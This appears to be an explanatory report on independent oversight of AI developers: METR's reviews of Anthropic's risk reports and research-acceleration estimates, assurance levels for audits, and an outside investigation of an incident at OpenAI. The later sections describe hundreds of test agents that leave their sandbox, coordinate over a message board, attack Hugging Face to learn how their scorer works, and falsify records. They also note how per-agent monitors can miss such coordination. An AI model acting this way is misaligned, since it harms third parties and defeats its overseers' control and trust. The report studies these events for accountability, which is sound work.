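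Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so refining the calculation would hardly reduce it. Even an argument that the catastrophe was impossible would leave a risk of one in a million if it were as likely to be flawed.

One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers which implies that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also contain serious mistakes without being retracted.

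One example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator that some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the flaw was harmless, but experts had relied on the argument for years without noticing it.

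When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument is a reason to raise the estimate, because the risk could be far higher than that but only slightly lower. With a middling probability, the same doubt could just as well mean that the risk is lower. No argument can remove all doubt about itself, but Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If each of two independent arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

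*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts that have to assess dangerous experiments. It mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be nearly that confident that an argument contains no mistake.

Anthropic's reports describe the risk as "very low", a much weaker claim than one in a billion, so the possibility of a flawed argument raises the estimate by a smaller factor. But arguments about AI are probably flawed much more often than arguments in physics, where the theories are better tested. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means one in 10,000, that the argument has a 5% chance of being seriously flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then about six in 10,000. If a review halved the chance of a serious flaw, the total would fall to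 about 3.5 in 10,000, which is a worthwhile reduction but still more than three times the stated risk.

METR also pointed out that people had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is somewhat like a second argument, but it is only partly independent of the first. A model that behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it was waiting for a better opportunity might behave well in public use for the same reason. Evidence that would hold even if the model were deceptive in this way, for example from studying its internals, would reduce the doubt more than another test of its behaviour.

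### How much assurance a review can give

No review removes all doubt, so readers need to know how much a particular one has removed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far others can rely on a review's conclusion. These differ from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues suggest for the EU code, which grade what an evaluator may see.

| Level | Time and access | A claim it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
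|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts and answers from several versions of a model, and written statements by the company | The evaluator found no evidence that this system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
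| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of logs, records of incidents and decisions, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any part of the company | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
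| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 relies mostly on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 audit would expose most concealment. An AAL-4 audit is meant to satisfy even a party that expects cheating, such as a government that has signed an AI treaty with a rival.

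Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were very unsure about both dates and about the costs.

METR's pilot review fits between the two lower levels. METR read unredacted documents and could interview staff, as at AAL-2, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's written answers, as at AAL-1. The conclusion that catastrophic risk is low is much broader than what Brundage and colleagues think either level can support. The safest reading is that METR's agreement depends on Anthropic having told the truth about what METR could not check.

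A review can also mislead readers about a company's overall risk if it accurately assesses a well-controlled public product but leaves out riskier internal models. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". METR reduced this danger in the Frontier Risk Report by asking for the companies' most capable internal models, although it had to trust the companies to identify them.

### When the developer chooses the evidence

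A reviewer of a risk report sees largely what the developer decides to show. During the pilot, METR was able to interview only one employee, a volunteer. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the interview and Anthropic's answers, but one person was unlikely to know about every subject on the checklist. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models.

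Some reviews are even less thorough. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new terms for evaluators in October, and they did not have the access described in that announcement. A reader who saw only that METR had reviewed another Anthropic report might assume that this review was as thorough as before.

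A reviewer can still learn things the developer didn't intend to reveal. METR's questions led to the finding about pressure on the models' reasoning, which contradicted Anthropic's first answer. METR also used evidence that Anthropic had not selected, including METR's own measurements of the models, outside research and the record of public use. A reviewer who has the private version of a report can also warn people about the public one. In November, METR said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" how much AI development at the company was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

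The checklist also offers some protection. A developer that leaves an awkward fact out of its report may not have said anything false, but if it also confirms that it knows of nothing else essential, it has made a false statement, and employees who can read the answer may object. This works only if employees know the fact and feel safe enough to speak up, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees across the industry feel less safe.

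These methods deal better with honest mistakes than with deliberate concealment. Anthropic corrected its answer about training because it investigated and told METR what it had found. A developer that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer, and METR would probably have had no way to disprove it.

Reviewers could go further by choosing records themselves. If 2% of a company's monitoring logs show a serious failure, a reviewer who picks 150 logs at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the company picks the 150, the reviewer may find none even if failures are common. Random selection would fit within AAL-2, which already provides for samples of logs. The company would not have to hand over everything, but the reviewer would need a complete list to choose from. If a company kept a whole system off the list, a reviewer would need something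 like the computing records envisaged at AAL-3 to discover it.

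## How an outside assessment revised the measured speed of AI development at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research twice in 2026. For the first review, it had a risk report, some private supplements and Anthropic's written answers. It then had eleven weeks to examine the company's internal data for the second review, and found that Anthropic was speeding up more than its public report had suggested.

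AI that helps build better AI could leave people less time to find and fix the dangers of one model before the next arrives. Research acceleration is the factor by which AI progress at a developer is faster than in an earlier period, whatever the cause. A factor of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did before. AI may have caused only part of the speedup, and whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on how large that part is.

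### The February argument and METR's reply in May

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, because it could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other sciences, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that the tests could rule out little, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

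METR thought the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The most sceptical answer to the main question was that the model was unlikely (defined as a chance below 50%) to become a replacement within three months, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. The form also referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged staff towards low estimates. METR's earlier trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

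Anthropic's argument considered only full automation, a flaw that a better survey would not have fixed. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, research could still move much faster and create the dangers Anthropic was worried about. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was "uncertain" whether that was enough to call the risk low.

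METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate an important field. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

METR recommended that Anthropic report measures that would give earlier warning, such as its research spending and its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much computing it needs to reach a given level of performance. METR received data on efficiency when it returned in August.

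### What Anthropic reported in August and September

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This time the report addressed acceleration as well as full automation. Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems and that AI sped up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low". According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company seemed less confident in that rating than before, because its best task-based tests could no longer measure improvement.

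METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

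That is the main reason METR gave for thinking the public report understated the acceleration. The public wording was as accurate for a figure of 1.3 as for 1.97, and readers could not have guessed that Anthropic thought the figure might already have passed 2. Publishing "roughly two" would not have revealed anything to competitors about how Anthropic had achieved the speed-up, so it is hard to see what secret the vaguer wording protected.

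In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the speed of development attributable to AI. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

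METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said the two organisations had started the process earlier in the year, well before the company agreed to embedded evaluators.

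Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train models, and historical data on how efficiently the company trained and ran its models. METR could also examine staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal forecasts. It held about 15 interviews on agreed subjects, excluding especially sensitive ones, and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

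Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for the models that mattered most to the result. METR chose its own analysis and could question the people who had produced the scores, but it did not take new measurements of the models.

Anthropic also cancelled METR's check of how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had started this work but had not reached a conclusion, so its assessment doesn't show whether safety research is receiving a fair share of the computing as development speeds up.

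As usual, METR took no payment. It disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR might also be biased towards finding danger, but Mowshowitz says its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

### Why the estimate rose to 1.9

On 5 November METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and its own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so analysts can compare models even when an old benchmark has become too easy for newer models.

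METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had previously made in two.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure exceeds the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

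The scores of the unreleased models helped METR distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump, and they made a lasting change more plausible. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after it released Opus 4.6, brought an unusually large gain, equal to almost three doublings of METR's time horizon. Judging by public models alone, Anthropic could have made one leap and otherwise kept to its old pace. That explanation would have looked better if the later models had improved at the old rate.

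| Estimate | Acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Less than 2 | Models up to 15 July |
| Anthropic's private August report | Just below 2, possibly more | The same period, with figures METR could read |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's own analysis |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Anthropic's own analysis |
| METR's benchmark estimate, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI scores, with newer unreleased models |
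| METR's overall estimate, November | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Benchmarks, internal data and interviews |

The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, and METR's interval includes both figures. METR's work mattered mainly because an outsider had examined the internal data and concluded that progress had roughly doubled, which neither Anthropic's August report nor its system cards had reported.

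### How solid is the benchmark figure?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what to assume about how hard the tasks were. Its alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The main analysis may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing them could distort the result. If the first explanation is right, much of the apparent doubling disappears.

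The earlier period may also have been slow for Anthropic, which would make a return to its normal pace look like acceleration. It wasn't slow for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score from any developer began rising 90% faster in April 2024, near the start of METR's baseline. Anthropic could still have lagged while other developers advanced.

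AECI covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress may be slower on messy, harder-to-define work. A model may become much better at fixing a specified bug without getting much better at deciding which experiment is worth running. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum scores on its benchmarks, which makes differences between the newest ones harder to measure.

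METR's overall conclusion therefore has a wider range than the benchmark estimate. The team was not unanimous, but METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept adding compute, which kept improving its models, but its compute did not grow faster than before. Other possible causes include AI assistance, additional staff and better ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

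METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

The interviews suggest how AI could have such an effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. People still ran the research, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff saw "signs of life".

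Anthropic's employees reported much bigger gains for themselves. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

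Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half to waiting for training runs. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so it moves only about 1.85 times as fast. The employees could therefore be right about a twelvefold gain on that kind of work, and their reports could still be consistent with METR's estimate.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity increase very unlikely, if the claim meant that AI helped as much as having every technical employee work four times as many hours.

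### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that from her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models gain certain abilities, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been passed.

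Anthropic assessed whether the speed of its research had doubled, counting only the acceleration caused by AI. In August it compared its research speed with what the speed would have been without AI, and in September it looked for a sustained doubling attributable to AI. A company that doubled its pace entirely by hiring would not meet that test.

If *g* is the total acceleration and *s* is AI's share of the increase, AI alone accounts for

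1 + *s*(*g* − 1).

METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 and its 80% share for AI give a speedup from AI alone of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. METR's overall estimate of 2 gives 1.8. Anthropic is therefore at or very near a doubling if every cause counts, but the central estimates fall short of that if only AI counts.

| Total acceleration | AI's contribution if its share is 50% | If its share is 80% | If its share is 100% |
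|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.25 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 2.8 | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, total acceleration would have to reach a factor of 2.25 for AI's contribution alone to double the pace of development. METR's intervals include that figure, so the evidence does not rule out such a doubling.

The calculation measures AI's contribution against the old rate of progress. Anthropic's August wording suggests a slightly different baseline, which is today's research without AI. If the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old rate, AI has multiplied it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. On this reading, the total would have to reach about 2.7. Both calculations leave out any help that AI already gave in 2024 and 2025, and counting it would raise the figures somewhat.

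All of these numbers describe October, but METR's verdict on the threshold concerns July. AI's share was probably smaller in July, so a crossing was less likely then than in October. But Anthropic had privately called it plausible that it exceeded a factor of 2. "Plausible" therefore seems the right word for July, and Cotra's stronger claim requires either a higher estimate than METR's or a threshold that counts every cause, not just AI.

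An early warning should not require certainty, because with a range as wide as 1.3 to 3, a company could be well past a doubling before anyone could demonstrate it. In February, Anthropic had said its risk reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that its model could not fully automate research. A similar rule for acceleration would require the company to act once it could no longer confidently rule out a doubling. By its own private account, it had reached that point by August.

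The delay matters more as the pace increases. METR published its view of the July models just over 16 weeks after the report's cut-off date. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in about seven months. It had also finished training two more models by then.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and therefore saw a significant risk of further acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its latest view. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Full self-improvement requires AI to go from assisting researchers to replacing them, and METR had found only early signs of that change.

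### The redactions and Anthropic's response

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The removed material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

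Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that a full account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

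This is a good reason to hide a new training method, but a weaker one to hide a figure that shows how fast Anthropic is improving but not how. Some of those figures may still reveal more than an outsider would expect. Readers can't tell how many of the redactions are of each kind. METR listed what was missing, but it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be so, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Other specialists could test those interpretations if the evidence were published, though that might not settle the matter. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the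 evidence and, if they kept it confidential, competitors would not see it.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". His agreement is some reassurance that METR did not misread the data, but Anthropic has competing interests in the result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the company planned to sell shares to the public later in November. News that its models are improving twice as fast may please investors but may also give regulators a reason to intervene.

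On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy and new steps on safety and security. To answer METR's criticism of the August report, Anthropic would have to give a numerical estimate of AI's contribution, with a range, and say which unreleased models it covers.

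## Investigating an incident after the fact

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured a trend across many models. Its investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 concerned a single event, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

An evaluator running a test sets the conditions and can repeat it with one detail changed. Investigators of an incident don't have to guess whether a model would do harm outside a simulation, because it already has. But they have to work out what happened and why from whatever records survive, and they can't rerun the event to see which detail mattered. At OpenAI, they couldn't even give new tasks to the model that drove the attack, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it.

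### The attack and the accounts of it

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some of their safeguards off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, cut off from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed most of the sequence:

- 4 to 7 July: Heavy use by agents brings down an internal system. OpenAI investigates, pauses a number of evaluations, replaces the system and approves a restart.
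- 8 July: Agents in the new runs begin leaving each other messages on an improvised message board.
- 11 July: Hundreds of them turn to attacking Hugging Face.
- 12 July: A large share of the agents stop at the same moment. The investigators don't know why.
- 13 July: Hugging Face shuts out the rest.
- 21 July: OpenAI makes its first public statement.
- 26 August: OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports.

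Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research and did this work under contract to METR. Both organisations published the report, but there was only one outside investigation.

The main accounts cover different aspects of the incident. OpenAI (2026) first described it as a security incident during a model evaluation. Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the agents' activity, the safeguards that failed and the company's fixes. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

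These accounts are only partly independent of one another. OpenAI used the outsiders' findings in its own analysis, and the outsiders took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. Hugging Face's account is the most independent of OpenAI, because OpenAI did not control the servers it describes. But Hugging Face could learn from those servers only what the agents did there, not why they did it.

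### What the outsiders added

| Question | OpenAI's account | What Wijk and colleagues found | Effect on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | Agents used a message board, as OpenAI told a security conference | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | Extended |
| Why did they attack? | At first, to steal solutions to the benchmark | Mainly to learn how the test was scored | Corrected in emphasis |
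| Which models were involved? | Mainly an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% of the agents ran on the research model and 5% on Sol | Confirmed, with figures added |
| When did the attack end? | 13 July | The agents' records agree, as does Hugging Face | Confirmed |
| Did the agents falsify records? | Not among the actions listed at the start of its August summary | About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small trials | Extended |

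The figures on scale changed the public's understanding of the incident more than they changed OpenAI's. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states still wrote to the company about how "OpenAI's agent", in the singular, had escaped. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. But SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* noted that OpenAI had already told the Black Hat security conference about the message board's role.

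The number of agents matters for prevention. If only one agent had escaped, OpenAI might have needed only a stronger barrier around each agent. But the July agents divided up the work and followed instructions from agents that acted as coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A monitor that reads one agent's record at a time could miss most of this coordination.

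OpenAI initially said, according to The Decoder's summary of its statement, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work, and 89 showed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts were the main motive for about 30. The early explanation therefore identified a real motive but omitted the more common one.

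The investigators also examined whether ExploitGym itself contributed, as OpenAI had asked them to. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Nobody planned this, but it gave agents facing those tasks a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. This explains part of the behaviour but does not excuse it, because the instructions made clear that only the intended method would count.

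### What OpenAI left outside the investigation

On 28 July METR proposed that AI companies log incidents of this kind and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The researchers would try to identify the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The next day METR, Redwood and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the Hugging Face case. They covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the benchmark.

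The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which was half of what METR had proposed to investigate. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The outside reviewers could therefore explain what the agents were trying to do in July, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way.

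Readers have only the company's word on that question. OpenAI said at Black Hat that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also found evidence that its training may inadvertently have played a part. These admissions are easier to believe because they don't flatter OpenAI, but no outsider has checked whether they are complete.

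### The records and the time available

The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They worked from about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The two sets overlapped, so the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in all, and they spent a total of six days on site.

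The extra records changed their understanding. For example, they had thought a name that kept appearing on the board referred to a phase of a project, but it belonged to an agent that was directing much of the work. To test how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

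Other evidence was lost when OpenAI replaced the overloaded system on 6 July and erased the messages that earlier agents had left there. The outsiders saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI copied the later messages on 20 July, but by then agents had gained enough control of the system to alter them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that any agent did so, but cannot rule it out.

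Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI assistants, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The assistants missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. One described an agent's plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious.

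The assistants also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected any. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send it the transcripts.

### Can written reasoning show a motive?

A model's written reasoning may leave out its real motive, but there is some reason to trust it in this case. METR (2025) had already used simple checks of written reasoning to catch cheating in its own tests, and concluded that the models knew users didn't want the cheating. The July agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but showed little interest in changing their written reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it, so they had less reason to disguise it.

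The motive also fits what the agents did. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. They did not submit them because they expected the scorer to check how they had found them. An agent that already has the answer has little need to steal it, but it may want to learn how to get past the check. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others. (They were mistaken about the check. OpenAI had not set one up, so they could have passed by handing in the answers.)

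The exact percentages are less certain. Wijk and colleagues did not inspect the classifications in detail, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. If the AI had wrongly put 15 of the 60 agents in the scorer group, the two motives would be tied. The 100 agents also joined after the attack had begun, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it. An agent that prompted the search for a way in was looking for records of other models' attempts at similar tasks. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined hoping to find something useful to share.

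An experiment could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could give new agents the same tasks in a sealed copy of the environment and tell half of them that the scorer checks only the final answer. If the reported motive is right, most agents in that half should submit the answer and leave outside targets alone. But the research model is no longer in use, so researchers could try this only on Sol or a later model.

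The agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face was not a belief that OpenAI had allowed it. In the samples of 10 to 30 transcripts that the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Others had ethical doubts but rarely acted on them.

### What one incident says about frequency

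The break-in shows that hundreds of agents can cooperate in a real attack that nobody asked for, but the share of agents that joined depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If it launched 30,000, about 2% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined.

As in AISI's July runs, the agents influenced each other, so the 700 attackers are closer to one case than to 700 independent ones, and neither figure is the probability that an agent will attack someone. To estimate a rate, investigators would need to know how many comparable batches of experiments OpenAI had run and how many had ended in a similar way, but the agreement excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Other incidents in 2026, including those from a contractor's misconfigured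 tests, show that this one was not unique, but not how many comparable batches there were.

### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

The outside investigators depended on OpenAI's consent, but a state can demand records by law. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and he sued on 16 November.

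California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. He also alleges that the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. By his account, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has tested any of these allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes.

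Even if the figure is accurate, its meaning is unclear. Bonta's office also called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", but an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone. The complaint's introduction doesn't define a loss of control or say how many tests OpenAI ran. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says the number is higher than OpenAI has disclosed or outside researchers have found. If so, the outside investigation covered a small part of the problem.

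OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited the technical and independent reports as part of an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80 in the remarks that NPR and Associated Press quoted.

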